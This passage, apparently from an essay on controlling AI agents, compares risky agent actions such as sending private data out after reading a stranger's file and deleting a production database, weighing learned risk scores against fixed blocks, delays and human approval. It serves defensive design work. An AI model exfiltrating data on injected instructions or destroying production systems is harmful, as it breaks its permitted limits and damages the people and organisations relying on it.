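| Agent sends private data outside after reading a stranger's file | No | Large | Poor, since attackers adapt | Fixed block, with approval for exceptions |
| Agent deletes a production database | No, without a delay or backup | Very large | Very few past cases | Fixed block or mandatory delay, plus approval |

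In the first two rows, an error does so little harm that an organisation can use its mistakes to improve the score. In the last two, it would have to suffer several disasters before it had enough data to set the weights. The refund and the settings change need both a score to sort ordinary cases and a fixed limit to cap the damage when the score is wrong.

An organisation can also move an action to a different row by changing the system around it. With a tested backup and a delay like Railway's, for example, a score might be good enough to decide which deletions a person needs to review. Sending data to an outside address is much harder to change this way, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.
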